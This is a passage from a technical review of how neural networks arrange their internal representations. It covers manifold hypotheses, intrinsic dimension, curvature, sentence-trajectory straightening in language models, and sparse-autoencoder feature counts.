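Brown and colleagues tested for separation using generative networks, which turn random noise into images. Such a network is continuous and its noise fills a connected region, so its outputs form a connected set. If real images fall into disconnected pieces, a single network has to place some of its images in the gaps, whereas a separate network for each class does not. Brown and colleagues compared these two approaches using the same amount of computation. As a control, they also trained separate networks on random groups of images. The table gives the Fréchet inception distance for each, a measure of image quality where lower is better.

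| Dataset | One network | One per class | One per random group |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 19.1 | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 51.2 | 36.8 | 61.1 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 89.8 | 83.7 | 77.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 146.7 | 133.3 | 154.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 145.0 | 209.9 | 146.5 |

Brown and colleagues read this as strong support for disconnected pieces, but only three of the five datasets clearly support that conclusion. On the house numbers, the random groups did best, and the standard errors of the other two scores are 12 and 15 points. On CIFAR-100, the networks for single classes did much worse, which Brown and colleagues attribute to too few images per class. Even a clear gain would not show that the gaps between classes are completely empty, since a continuous network can stretch the noise so that very few images land in them.

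They then estimated the dimension of each class with the Levina–Bickel formula and the harmonic mean. On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, but not on the house numbers, the estimates ranged widely between classes and were mostly consistent across values of *k*. A handwritten 1 plausibly needs fewer numbers to describe than an 8, and classes with higher estimates were also harder to classify. But differences in density can also produce different estimates, so the evidence is better for a difference at the scale of the sample than for a difference in limit dimension.

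A recent alternative, the "variety hypothesis", lets the pieces touch. It was introduced in 2025, and *Testing Algebraic Complete Intersections* (2026) describes it as the hypothesis that the data lie near an algebraic variety, the set of solutions to some polynomial equations. A variety can have parts of different dimension that meet. For example, the equations xz = 0 and yz = 0 describe a plane and a line through it. The hypothesis fixes the variety's dimension and limits the degree of the polynomials. The degree limit serves the same purpose as the reach, since polynomials of unlimited degree could pass through every data point.

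### Clusters that form late in a classifier

Data may form different clusters at a hidden layer than at the input. A continuous layer cannot split a connected set, but it can leave so few points in the middle that the data form two dense clusters. For example, applying tanh(10x) to points spread evenly between −1 and 1 still gives a connected interval of dimension 1, but 85% of the points now lie within 0.1 of one of its ends.

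Doimo, Ansuini and colleagues (2020), in *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks*, looked for such clumps in ResNet152, using 300 photographs from each of 300 ImageNet categories. They estimated the density around each point from its *k* nearest neighbours and took as a peak any point denser than all its neighbours, unless it was itself a neighbour of a denser point. Every other point joined the cluster of its nearest neighbour of higher density. They then found the saddle between each pair of neighbouring peaks, the densest point on the border, and merged the peaks if

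ln(density at the peak) − ln(density at the saddle) < 2Z · √[ (4k + 2) / (k(k + 1)) ]

where *Z* sets the level of confidence. With *k* = 30 and *Z* = 2 the threshold is 1.45, so a peak has to be more than four times as dense as the saddle to survive.

The data density had two large peaks at the input, which roughly separated light images from dark ones. The network had erased this structure by layer 34, and it later formed clusters of animals and objects, then of single categories.

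The last step was abrupt. On average, only 10% of an image's 30 nearest neighbours belonged to its own category at layer 142, but 72% did ten layers later. Between layers 10 and 142, half of an image's neighbours changed every 20 to 30 layers, whereas 45% changed at layer 142 alone. At layer 151, some images already had neighbours almost entirely from their own category while others had almost none. Doimo and colleagues compare this to nucleation, in which small regions of an ordered phase appear suddenly in a disordered liquid. They saw the same late jump in VGG networks and other ResNets. In a vision transformer the change is more gradual, and Doimo reports that peaks already appear in the middle of the network.

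A union of one manifold per category may suit the last layers of a classifier, but it describes the middle layers poorly, because the categories overlap there in one dense region. Testing for a manifold is also hardest in the middle layers. At layer 34, where the estimated dimension is highest, one image was among the nearest neighbours of 75,663 of the 90,000 images. Any test that counts neighbours in small balls assumes that each neighbourhood is a small patch, which can't be true when most of them contain the same image.

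### Token embeddings

Robinson and colleagues ran the most direct test on language models, using token embeddings, the fixed vectors that a model assigns to its tokens before the first layer. They tested the embeddings of GPT-2, Llemma 7B (a model for mathematics), Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B. For each token, they counted the other tokens within distance *r* and plotted the logarithm of the count against ln *r*.

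In their manifold test, Robinson and colleagues take as the null hypothesis that the tokens are a sample from a manifold without a boundary and with a given reach. The plot is then a straight line whose slope is the dimension, so they reject the hypothesis at any token where the slope changes significantly, at a level of 0.001. They also tested a looser null hypothesis, in which the tokens come from a fibre bundle. This is a manifold with a long-range part, the base, and extra short-range directions, the fibres, attached in the same way at every point. On a long, narrow strip, for example, small balls grow like areas, with slope 2, and balls wider than the strip grow like lengths, with slope 1. They prove that on a fibre bundle the slope can only fall as the radius grows, so they reject this hypothesis where the slope rises significantly.

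The table shows how many tokens failed each test. The last two columns are calculations from their figures, explained below.

| Model | Tokens | Reject manifold | Reject fibre bundle | Manifold rejections expected by chance | Smallest manifold p-value × number of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 19 | 50 | 0.0014 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 1 | 32 | 0.0001 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 3 | 32 | 0.008 |
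| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0 | 50 | 0.008 |

Only about one token in a thousand failed, which is roughly what a threshold of 0.001 would produce by chance. Robinson and colleagues describe their p-values as accounting for multiple testing. The counts stand if that adjustment covers the tens of thousands of tokens, but if it covers only the several radii at each token, most of the rejections could be chance. In that case the smallest p-values are safer evidence, and all four stay below 0.01 even when multiplied by the number of tokens, which is a strict correction. One irregular token is enough to reject a manifold with the assumed reach, so the main conclusion probably survives. For fibre bundles, the same correction leaves a single significant token, "Xan" in GPT-2.

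This also weakens attempts to explain which tokens fail. GPT-2's list includes "chemist", "laughable" and "Disney", Mistral's includes "ember" and "monitor", and Pythia's includes "psychotic", "1990" and "Hebrew". Pythia's list contains many ordinary words, although Robinson and colleagues describe its tokens as nearly all word fragments or meaningless strings. Following earlier work on word vectors, they suggest that irregular points reflect words with several meanings, such as "affect" and "monitor", which can be nouns or verbs. But many common English words have several meanings, so this idea needs to be checked against the tokens that passed.

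A rejection may mean that the vectors branch or come to a point near the token, or that they lie on a smooth manifold that bends more sharply than the test assumed. Robinson and colleagues set the reach by inspecting plots for a random sample of tokens, and they acknowledge that if the true reach is smaller, a rejection would indicate high curvature instead of a singularity.

A second argument against a single manifold is that the dimension varies too much from token to token. In Mistral, the middle half of the small-radius estimates runs from 9 to 220. Some of this spread must be estimation error, since the slope at each token is estimated from few neighbours. In Llemma, at least three quarters of the tokens have an estimate of 4,096, the full number of coordinates. At that slope, the number of neighbours doubles when the radius grows by 0.017%, so the nearby tokens are all almost the same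 distance from the given token. A sample of 32,016 points is too small to establish that the tokens vary in 4,096 directions.

Robinson and colleagues also ask whether irregular embeddings affect a model's output. They prove that, for a generic transformer, the irregularities carry over to the output if the number of output tokens collected is more than 2*wd*/ℓ and at most *w*. Here *w* is the number of input tokens, ℓ is the ambient dimension, and *d* is the dimension of a manifold that contains all the embeddings. For Mistral they take *d* = 48 and obtain a minimum of 97 tokens. However, 48 is the median of the local estimates, and a manifold that contains every token must have at least the highest local dimension. They predict that prompts with irregular tokens will give less stable answers, but leave the experiments to future work.

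### Why a finite vocabulary gives dimension zero

Schulte and Rügamer take a shorter route to a stronger conclusion. A model has a finite vocabulary, so its token embeddings are a finite set of points. Texts are finite sequences of tokens, and one can list all of them, first the texts of one token, then those of two, and so on. The representations at any layer can therefore also be listed, and any such countable set has Hausdorff dimension zero. The pointwise dimension is zero too. If one representation *y* has probability *c*, every ball around it holds at least *c*, however small the radius, and so

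0 ≤ ln μ(B(y, r)) / ln r ≤ ln c / ln r → 0 as r → 0

The argument needs no assumption about the layers, not even that they are continuous.

Stored images are also finite in number, since each pixel takes one of a limited set of values. Taken only as sets of stored numbers, images and tokens both have dimension zero, as does any set of activations that a computer can record. Schulte and Rügamer do not apply the argument to images, because they regard pixel values as a rounded record of light, which varies continuously. We can imagine one photograph changing smoothly into another, but there is no token halfway between "dog" and "seven". This distinction is reasonable, but it concerns what the numbers represent.

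The result therefore rules out the hypothesis for text only when it is read as a claim about limit dimension, and has little bearing on distances that a sample can resolve. With a vocabulary of 50,000 there are about 10⁹⁴ texts of 20 tokens. If their representations were spread evenly through a 20-dimensional cube of side 1, they would be about 0.00002 apart and would look continuous at any larger scale. Most of those texts are nonsense. If only ten tokens were plausible at each step, 10²⁰ texts would remain, about 0.1 apart. A sample of 10,000 texts would have a spacing of about 0.63, so even then the gaps between neighboring texts would be too small for the sample to reveal.

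### What remains for hidden layers

Mabrok defends the manifold hypothesis for the layers after the embedding. In his version, all the representations at a layer lie on one smooth, compact, connected manifold with far fewer dimensions than the ambient space. He regards the result of Robinson and colleagues as complementary because it concerns only the raw embeddings. He treats his dimension estimates of about 20 as confirmation of the hypothesis for the later layers.

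Dimension estimates cannot confirm Mabrok's manifold hypothesis, since a cloud of points with several pieces or branches can give the same estimate. The hypothesis as stated is also too easy to satisfy. A real model accepts texts only up to some maximum length, so it has finitely many possible representations at each layer, and a smooth closed curve can pass through all of them. The same is true of the embeddings that Robinson and colleagues tested, which is why their null hypothesis includes a reach. Mabrok's hypothesis needs a similar limit before any measurement could contradict it.

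Some evidence suggests that representations in later layers lie on separate pieces rather than a single manifold. Cai and colleagues (2021) found isolated clusters as well as low-dimensional manifolds in contextual word vectors, which depend on the sentence a word appears in. The clusters are consistent with the same-word groups that Osman and colleagues found. If each word has its own group, a union of manifolds, one per word, describes the representations more naturally than a single manifold. Those groups loosen near the output, so the description would have to change with depth, as it does in ResNet152.

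A version of the hypothesis that measurements could refute would be approximate, as in *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis*. It would claim that most representations at a layer lie within a stated distance of a set with a stated dimension and reach, or of several such sets. The slope test of Robinson and colleagues could check parts of this claim at any layer, because it needs only the distances between points. It took about 12 hours per model on an ordinary processor. The test would miss any branch or gap smaller than the spacing between neighbouring sample points.

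## How curved the representations are

A cloud that bends, as the ring does, can vary in few directions around each point and still spread over many directions as a whole. Ansuini and colleagues used this to argue that representations lie on curved manifolds. Their main evidence was that VGG-16's last hidden layer had an estimated intrinsic dimension of 18 but about 200 principal components. They also took the smooth decay of the eigenvalues as a sign of curvature, but this evidence is weak because a flat cloud that varies gradually less from one direction to the next also has a smooth spectrum.

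Estimator bias does not explain the gap, because TwoNN does not return low numbers for every cloud with this covariance. Ansuini and colleagues ran it on their Gaussian cloud, which has the same covariance but is flat by construction. The estimate was far higher and kept growing with sample size, while the estimate for the real cloud stayed stable. They put the difference at two orders of magnitude, which is probably too much. By a rough calculation, a Gaussian cloud with 90% of its variance in 200 components gives an estimate below 100, even from 10,000 points. But a fivefold difference is still enough to rule out bias as the explanation.

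### A curved sheet or many flat pieces

This gap implies curvature only if the cloud is a single sheet. Suppose the cloud instead consists of twelve separate flat pieces, each extending in 18 directions of its own. A point's nearest neighbours lie in its own piece, so the estimated dimension is about 18. Together the pieces extend in 216 directions, so principal component analysis needs about 200 components to reach 90% of the variance, even though no piece is curved. A classifier may well have separate pieces for separate classes. A similar gap can also arise when each point combines a few of many fixed directions. The gap therefore shows only that the cloud is not one flat sheet.

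One can tell the two cases apart by measuring how the tangent plane turns between neighbouring points. The tangent plane is the flat space that touches the manifold at a point and has the same dimension. It turns steadily along a ring, but on a set of flat pieces it stays fixed within each piece and changes abruptly from one piece to the next.

*A Geometric Perspective on Autoencoders* (2023) describes a measure of this kind that Lee and Park proposed. Let *P* be the matrix that projects vectors onto the tangent space. The measure is the sum of the squared rates at which the entries of *P* change along the manifold. On a ring of radius *R*, *P* at angle θ has entries sin²θ, −sin θ cos θ (twice) and cos²θ, and the squares of their derivatives add up to 2. Moving one unit of length changes the angle by 1/*R*, so the measure is 2/*R*² per squared unit of length. It is zero for a straight line.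 This is extrinsic curvature, or bending relative to the surrounding space. A sheet of paper rolled into a tube has extrinsic curvature, although distances along the paper stay the same.

Curvature is hard to measure in activations. Estimating an 18-dimensional tangent plane takes at least 18 neighbours, and the manifold may curve over the distance they cover. Planes estimated from different neighbours also differ by chance, which can be mistaken for curvature.

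### Measuring the bending directly

Near any point, the gap between a smooth surface and its tangent plane grows with the square of the distance *x* from that point. On a ring of radius *R*, the gap is about *x*²/(2*R*) and the curvature is 1/*R*. A *d*-dimensional surface in *D*-dimensional space has *d* principal curvatures for each of the *D* − *d* directions perpendicular to its tangent plane.

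Kaufman and Azencot (2023), in *Data Representations' Study of Latent Image Manifolds*, estimated the principal curvatures of representations in image classifiers. Image datasets contain too few close neighbours for this, so they generated neighbours for each image. They split the image into a sum of simpler patterns and produced 1,024 versions, each leaving out a different combination of the ten faintest patterns. They ran all the versions through the network, fitted a tangent plane and a quadratic surface to their representations at each layer, and averaged the absolute values of the principal curvatures.

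In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the average curvature was 0.00016 at the input and 3.0 at the output. It rose steeply in the first block, stayed fairly level through most of the network, and rose steeply again at the last layer. In trained networks generally, the level stretch was at around 0.1. Other convolutional networks had similar profiles, but untrained networks became flat in their later layers. Networks with a larger jump at the last layer tended to be more accurate. Intrinsic dimension did not reliably indicate how curved a layer was.

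The near-zero value at the input follows from the method. Each version of an image is the original minus some of a fixed set of faint patterns, so all the versions lie in a flat space, even if the set of natural images is curved. The later values measure how strongly the network bends a small flat patch, not how the representations of different photographs are arranged.

The measured curvature of a layer also depends on the scale of its activations and on its width. Doubling every activation halves the curvature. If the same total bending is spread evenly over *m* perpendicular directions, the average curvature is proportional to 1/√*m*. The output has only 10 coordinates, so a layer with thousands could look dozens of times flatter for this reason alone. Part of the jump in curvature at the last layer may therefore come from the drop in width.

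Curvature also depends on scale. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so it maps a small enough flat patch to a flat patch. All bending occurs at creases, where a unit switches on or off, and smooth curvature appears only over patches large enough to cover many creases.

This may help explain an apparent conflict about untrained networks. According to Kaufman and Azencot, Poole and colleagues (2016) found that a circular path of inputs became more curved from layer to layer in networks with random weights. A large circle crosses many more creases than a patch made by removing faint patterns. The two studies may also have used random weights of different sizes, which affects how strongly a network stretches and folds its input. *Dextr* (2025) uses the circle's curvature to rank network designs before training, on the grounds that a network which bends the circle sharply can respond finely to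 small changes in its input.

Mabrok measured two quantities at each layer of six small language models, using the same vectors as for the dimension estimates. The share of variance in a neighbourhood that fell outside its main principal directions was around 0.00001 at all layers. The amount that the tangent plane turned between neighbouring points stayed bounded. Mabrok concludes that the manifold is smooth and locally close to flat.

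Neither result is strong evidence for this. A group of *k* points varies in at most *k* − 1 directions, so if the "main" directions include nearly all of these, little variation is left over, however much the cloud bends. Any finite set of measurements is also bounded. How much the tangent plane turns is the right quantity to measure, but its size means little without a comparison, such as the same measurement on a flat cloud with the same number of points. Mabrok describes the curvature as broadly stable across layers but also reports how much it decays after the first layer, so the trend with depth is unclear.

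### Paths through the representations

A path is easier to measure than a manifold, because the order of its points fixes which ones to compare. Let x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on be the representations of successive video frames or tokens at one layer, and let vₖ = xₖ₊₁ − xₖ be the step between two of them. The turning angle θ is the angle between successive steps:

cos θₖ = (vₖ · vₖ₊₁) / (|vₖ| |vₖ₊₁|)

The angle between successive steps along a path of activations is 0° where the path is straight and 180° where it turns back on itself. Unlike the curvature of a surface, this angle does not change when all the activations double.

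Hénaff and colleagues proposed in 2019 that the brain straightens the path that its representation of a natural video follows, so that it can predict what comes next by extending the line. They inferred the curvature of people's internal paths from how well those people could tell frames apart, and found that the visual system straightens natural videos. *Primary visual cortex straightens natural video trajectories* examines whether the effect also appears in the activity of neurons. *The second visual area straightens natural video trajectories* reports further tests on people, using six videos, in which the median turning angle fell by 46° at the centre of gaze, 59° just outside it and 40° in the periphery.

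Hosseini and Fedorenko (2023) applied the idea to text in *Large language models implicitly learn to straighten neural sentence trajectories*. They note that Hénaff's group saw no straightening in AlexNet and suspected that straightening requires training on prediction. That explanation may be too narrow, since *Brain-like representational straightening of natural movies in robust feedforward neural networks* (2023) reports straightening in networks that process each frame separately. *Pixel-level Scene Understanding in One Token* (2026) found that, among self-supervised image models, DINOv2 represents videos as jagged paths and the paper's own model, CroBo, as smooth ones.

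Hosseini and Fedorenko ran 8,408 sentences of 6 to 19 words through the 48-layer GPT2-XL. The average turning angle fell by roughly ten degrees from the first layer to the middle ones. It then stayed level for some sentences and rose again for others, perhaps because the model has to convert its representations back into words. The angle did not fall this way in an untrained GPT2-XL.

The fall in curvature was larger in bigger models of the same family. Hosseini and Fedorenko also trained four copies of the smallest standard GPT-2 on different amounts of text. The fall was minimal after 1 million words, grew with 10 million and 100 million, and did not grow further with 1 billion. They then gave GPT2-XL the first three tokens of 5,815 sentences and generated seven more, taking the most probable token each time. From about layer 7, the generated sentences had straighter paths than the originals.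 Sentences with less predictable words had more curved paths, but the correlation was weak, peaking at around 0.2 near layer 20.

### Straighter, but far from straight

Hosseini and Fedorenko suggest that straight paths let a model predict its next state by linear extrapolation, which means repeating its last step. The angles they plot for single sentences run from about 100° to 130°, even at layer 20. If successive steps have equal length and the angle between them is θ, repeating the last step misses the next state by 2 sin(θ/2) step lengths, while predicting no change misses it by one. The table compares paths with different angles.

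| Path | Turning angle | Error of linear extrapolation, in steps |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0° | 0 |
| Extrapolation ties with predicting no change | 60° | 1.00 |
| Each step in a new random direction | 90° | 1.41 |
| Sentence in a middle layer (illustrative) | 110° | 1.64 |
| Unrelated points | 120° | 1.73 |

If unrelated points each lie at squared distance *s* from a common centre, in independent random directions, each step between them has a squared length of about 2*s*. Two successive steps share the middle point with opposite signs, so their dot product is about −*s*. The cosine of the angle between them is therefore about −1/2, and the angle is about 120°.

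So the sentence paths are only slightly straighter than a series of unrelated points, and repeating the last step would predict the next state less accurately than assuming no change. Extrapolation might still work within a few directions, but the overall angle does not show whether it does. *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs* (2026) found almost no persistence of direction from one word to the next at the layer that makes the prediction, and concluded that the model does not use the path in its processing.

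A slow drift in context is enough to explain the fall. If the unrelated points also share a component that moves by the same vector at every step, with a squared length of *s*/4 per step, the cosine becomes (−1 + 0.25)/(2 + 0.25) = −1/3, and the angle drops from 120° to about 110°. Hosseini and Fedorenko mention this alternative explanation and acknowledge that they did not test whether straightening causes better prediction. The results for the model's own sentences do not settle this either, because always choosing the most probable token tends to produce repetitive text.

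Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, measured straightening relative to the first layer in Gemma-2-27B. On 600 narrative passages, it began in the early layers, peaked in layers 15 to 25 and decreased towards the output. It was weaker when they shuffled the tokens.

They then assigned 36 common words to the points of a 6 × 6 grid and gave the model random walks over it as context. As the walk got longer, the model learned which words were neighbours, and its paths over new five-word walks straightened by 0.75 standard deviations in the same middle layers. Straightening correlated at 0.99 with the scores the model gave to valid next words, but across only five context lengths. In tasks with solved examples, paths straightened where the prompt repeated a template. This straightening did not predict whether the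 model solved the task, so straight paths are not a general sign that a model has learned from its context.

*Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* (2026) found that straightening within a text was strongest at the last word of a sentence, where local intrinsic dimension was also highest. Surprisal and step length peaked just after that word. Averaging the angle over each sentence hides this variation.

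### Whether networks flatten their manifolds

Ansuini and colleagues describe leading theories of vision in which each processing stage untangles and flattens the manifold of an object's images. They argue that deep networks may not need to do this, and that lowering the dimension matters more for making categories separable by a flat boundary. Kaufman and Azencot see the rising curvature they measured as support for this view.

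The main evidence for flattening comes from Brahma and colleagues, who found that manifolds became flatter with depth in deep belief networks, an early type of layered network, on face images and points from a rolled-up sheet. Kaufman and Azencot object that this method measures distances along a graph of neighbouring points, which may be unreliable when the points are sparse. They also cite a 2018 study by Shao and colleagues that found nearly flat manifolds in variational autoencoders, which learn to compress and regenerate images. Neither kind of network has to classify photographs, so these results do not directly conflict with those for classifiers. Kaufman and Azencot also found that training with mixup, which uses blends of two images, made the intermediate layers flatter but left the output highly curved.

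Straighter sentence paths do not imply flatter manifolds, although Hosseini and colleagues interpret theirs that way. A path can zigzag across a flat surface or follow a curved one with only small turns. The angles describe the order of a text's points, not the shape of the surface they lie on.

The evidence that the estimated dimension falls in the later layers of classifiers is much stronger than the evidence that the manifolds stay curved. Many studies found the fall in dimension. The claim about curvature depends on a gap between linear and intrinsic dimension, which flat pieces could also produce, and on curvature measured in artificial patches. High accuracy doesn't show whether the manifolds are curved, because a flat boundary can separate two small spheres as easily as two small flat discs.

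Rendered objects, like the 40 that Ansuini and colleagues used, would allow a more direct test. Turning an object by one degree moves its representation along one tangent direction, and small changes in position and size give others, so the tangent plane could be estimated without searching for neighbours. Repeating this at nearby views would show how much the plane turns at each layer, relative to the size of the object's cloud of representations there.

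## How the dimension of the whole cloud relates to single features

Estimates of intrinsic dimension for language models are mostly in the tens, but sparse autoencoders, the most common tool for listing a layer's features, now list up to millions of features in the same kind of activations (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025, *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*). These numbers do not conflict, because the dimension reflects how many ways neighbouring points differ, while the list covers every feature that occurs anywhere in the data.

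In this line of work, a feature is a property of the input that the network represents as a direction in activation space, such as a text being in French or mentioning a city. A representation is a sum of these directions, each multiplied by the strength of its property. Most features have strength zero on most inputs, which is called sparse activity. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes the superposition hypothesis, in which a network encodes more features than it has dimensions by using nearly perpendicular directions. A wide layer has room for many such directions, since two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are typically within about one degree of perpendicular. In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026), a layer has far fewer active features than neurons, far fewer neurons than features, and far fewer features than combinations of active features.

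A sparse autoencoder learns a matrix *D*, whose columns are the feature directions, and a list of strengths *z* for each representation *x*. Training minimizes

|x − Dz|² + λR(z)

where the penalty *R* favours lists that are mostly zero. The entries of *z* are called latents, and the full set of directions is the dictionary.

### Two features out of a hundred

Suppose a layer has 100 units and 100 features with perpendicular directions. Each input activates two features at random, with strengths drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. The covariance matrix then has 100 equal eigenvalues, so the participation ratio is 100. But each point lies in the plane spanned by its two active features, so the cloud is a union of planes and its limit dimension is 2.

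There are 100 · 99 / 2 = 4,950 such planes, so a sample of 10,000 points puts about two on each. Suppose a point has strength 1.0 on feature A and 0.4 on feature B. About 200 other points have A but not B. The closest of these have nearly the same strength on A and very little of their other feature. They lie just over 0.4 away because they lack B. The chance that the point's own plane contains another point within that distance is only about one in ten, so the nearest neighbours come mostly from other planes.

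These neighbours are all at least 0.4 away, so their distances are similar and the estimate comes out above 2. By a rough calculation, TwoNN would return about 6 from 10,000 points and about 4 from 100,000 points, or about 20 per plane. The estimate approaches 2 only with much larger samples. The same cause produces the local and global regimes that Osman and colleagues found for words, with word clusters in place of planes.

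Superposition makes the counts diverge further. With 400 features in the same 100 coordinates, there are 79,800 planes, each still two-dimensional, and the linear dimension cannot exceed 100. The number of features therefore cannot be determined from either dimension.

With realistic numbers, no sample can fill the pieces. If 30 out of 10,000 features are active at a time, there are more than 10⁸⁷ possible combinations. Language surely uses only a small fraction of them, but probably still too many for 10,000 texts to cover. The same problem arises in a much smaller synthetic test. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) builds its test activations by adding 4 of 256 features, which allows about 175 million combinations, but trains on only about 12 million activations, so most combinations never occur in training.

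### How features add up

If two parts of a representation vary independently, their intrinsic dimensions add. Suppose the parts lie in perpendicular subspaces and have dimensions d₁ and d₂. A neighbour is close to a point only if it is close in both parts, and because the parts are independent, the probabilities multiply:

r^(d₁) · r^(d₂) = r^(d₁ + d₂)

The number of directions that principal component analysis finds also adds in this case.

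In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested whether a network tracks independent processes separately. They trained small transformers on sequences produced by five independent processes running in parallel. To predict well, the network has to track the state of each process, which takes two numbers per process. Tracking the processes separately needs 5 · 2 = 10 dimensions, while tracking every combination of their states needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242. The number of principal components needed to explain 95% of the variance fell from around 100 before training and settled at 11.

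The linear dimension shows which of the two arrangements the network uses, but the intrinsic dimension cannot. When the processes are independent, the ten separate numbers determine the combined state. The combined states therefore form a curved surface of at most ten dimensions, even though that surface spans 242 linear dimensions.

Shai and colleagues also replaced some tokens with random ones. Tracking the processes separately then lost information useful for prediction, but the networks' representations still settled near ten dimensions first and expanded only later in training. This is good evidence that transformers are biased toward representing processes separately, at least on synthetic data built from separate processes.

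A feature's shape determines how much it adds to each dimension. The table gives this amount for a single feature that is independent of the others.

| Feature | Adds to intrinsic dimension | Adds to linear dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Strength that varies along a straight line | 1 | 1 |
| Angle on a circle, such as the day of the year | 1 | 2 |
| Position on the surface of a sphere | 2 | 3 |
| Present or absent, with one fixed strength | 0 | 1 |
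| One of 50 words, each with its own perpendicular direction | 0 | 49 |

The zeros hold only in small neighbourhoods, where all of a point's neighbours share its word.

A layer can also raise the linear dimension without raising the intrinsic dimension. For example, ReLU can bend a straight line at a corner (*Logit-Based Losses Limit the Effectiveness of Feature Knowledge Distillation*, 2025).

Circles can make the linear dimension at most twice the intrinsic dimension, so they cannot explain the gap between an intrinsic dimension of 18 and a linear dimension of 200 in the last hidden layer of VGG-16. Curves that wind through many directions could explain it.

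A feature whose range is small compared with the distance between neighbours barely affects the estimate. For a 20-dimensional cloud and a feature whose standard deviation is 5% of that distance, Capelli's formula for noise gives an increase of about 0.1 instead of 1. The same feature could add a full dimension in a denser sample. It might also strongly affect the network's output, since a later layer can amplify small differences.

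Features that depend on one another can add fewer dimensions than there are features. If one feature's strength is always twice another's, together they add 1 to both the intrinsic and the linear dimension. If one's strength is the square of the other's, they add 1 to the intrinsic dimension and 2 to the linear one. If the relationship is imperfect, the number they add depends on the measure and the scale. Two features with equal variance and a correlation of 0.9 have a participation ratio of 2 / (1 + 0.9²), or about 1.1. Their intrinsic dimension is 2 at distances smaller than the independent part of their variation, and close to 1 at larger distances.

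### Sentences with fewer independent parts

*Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime* (Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2024) tested how dimension responds to the number of independent parts in a text. The researchers generated 17-word sentences from a template with 12 open slots, such as a nationality, a job and an animal, and 50 possible words for each slot. In one dataset they chose the 12 words independently. In three others they tied neighbouring slots together in groups of two, three or four, so that only six, four or three independent choices remained. All the words stayed equally frequent.

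One study measured the last-token representations of 10,000 sentences at a time in Pythia models of seven sizes, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. It estimated the intrinsic dimension with TwoNN and took the linear dimension to be the number of principal components that explain 99% of the variance. Both dimensions were higher when the sentences had more independent parts, as the addition rule predicts. This held in every model, and at every layer of the Pythia models plotted.

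The estimates rank the datasets correctly but do not measure how many parts each one has. Lee and colleagues suggest that capable models recover the degrees of freedom in their inputs, but the intrinsic dimension differed by about 25 between the sentences with 12 independent choices and those with three, a difference of only nine choices. Choosing a word therefore seems to add more than one dimension on average, probably because 50 words for jobs or animals differ from one another in several ways. Combining the words could also increase the difference, as could the effect of sample density on TwoNN.

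The linear dimension was around a thousand and grew in proportion to model width, while the intrinsic dimension stayed in the tens. If the linear dimension only counted the features in the sentences, it should not follow the width so closely. Wider models may represent more features of the same sentence, but they also have more directions over which to spread small amounts of variance, and a 99% threshold counts many directions that have little variance.

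When Lee and colleagues shuffled the words within each sentence, the linear dimension rose and the intrinsic dimension fell. They conclude that linear dimension reflects the surface form of the text and intrinsic dimension reflects its meaning. They measured surface complexity by the size of each dataset after compression with gzip. Across the datasets, this size had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 1.0 with linear dimension in seven of the nine models. Its correlation with intrinsic dimension was between −0.36 and 0.05.

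The weak correlation between intrinsic dimension and compressed size mostly reflects the effect of shuffling. Shuffled text compresses less well, so any quantity that falls when the words are shuffled will tend not to increase with compressed size. The evidence linking intrinsic dimension to meaning comes more from the timing of changes during training. In Pythia, the dimension of shuffled text began to collapse at around step 1,000, when scores on language tasks also began to rise. But shuffling also changes which words come last, and that affects the dimension estimate for reasons unrelated to meaning.

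### Counting the active features

If the features of a sparse autoencoder correspond to independent factors, the number active at a point should be comparable to the local dimension. Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?*, compared the two on two datasets of known dimension. One had three flat pieces of 4 dimensions each in 40 coordinates, and the other had four curved pieces of 5, 5, 10 and 10 dimensions in 100 coordinates. They trained five models: three kinds of sparse autoencoder, a variational autoencoder (which adds noise to its latents), and VAEase, their hybrid of the two types. They also applied all five to 512-coordinate activations from an intermediate layer of a Pythia model. The table gives the number of active latents for each piece and the average number for Pythia.

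| Model | Flat pieces (true: 4, 4, 4) | Curved pieces (true: 5, 5, 10, 10) | Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, penalty on total strength | 10, 11, 8 | 20, 26, 39, 29 | 38.2 |
| Sparse, logarithmic penalty | 8, 8, 8 | 15, 28, 39, 31 | 58.2 |
| Sparse, fixed number of latents | 10, 10, 7 | 10, 12, 18, 19 | 30.0 |
| Variational autoencoder | 13, 13, 13 | 17, 21, 20, 19 | 87.9 |
| VAEase | 5, 4, 4 | 5, 5, 11, 11 | 22.5 |

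The standard sparse autoencoders used about two latents for each dimension of a flat piece. The version with a fixed number of active latents could use only four per input, so it must have used different sets of four for different points on the same piece. The variational autoencoder tends to use one set of latents for all inputs, which explains why its count of 13 is close to 12, the total number of dimensions over the three pieces.

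VAEase came close to the true dimension on both datasets. Lu and colleagues prove that, as the noise vanishes, the best possible solution of its training objective uses exactly as many latents for each piece as that piece has dimensions. The proof requires the total number of latents to be at least the sum of the pieces' dimensions, and it does not guarantee that training finds this solution.

The true dimension of Pythia's activations is unknown. The VAEase count of 22.5 is close to the TwoNN peaks of around 20 that Mabrok found in similarly small language models, which is encouraging but may be a coincidence. The number of active latents in a sparse autoencoder depends on the strength of its penalty, and the 30 in the table is the number that Lu and colleagues allowed. None of the models reconstructed the activations perfectly, so every count leaves out some variation.

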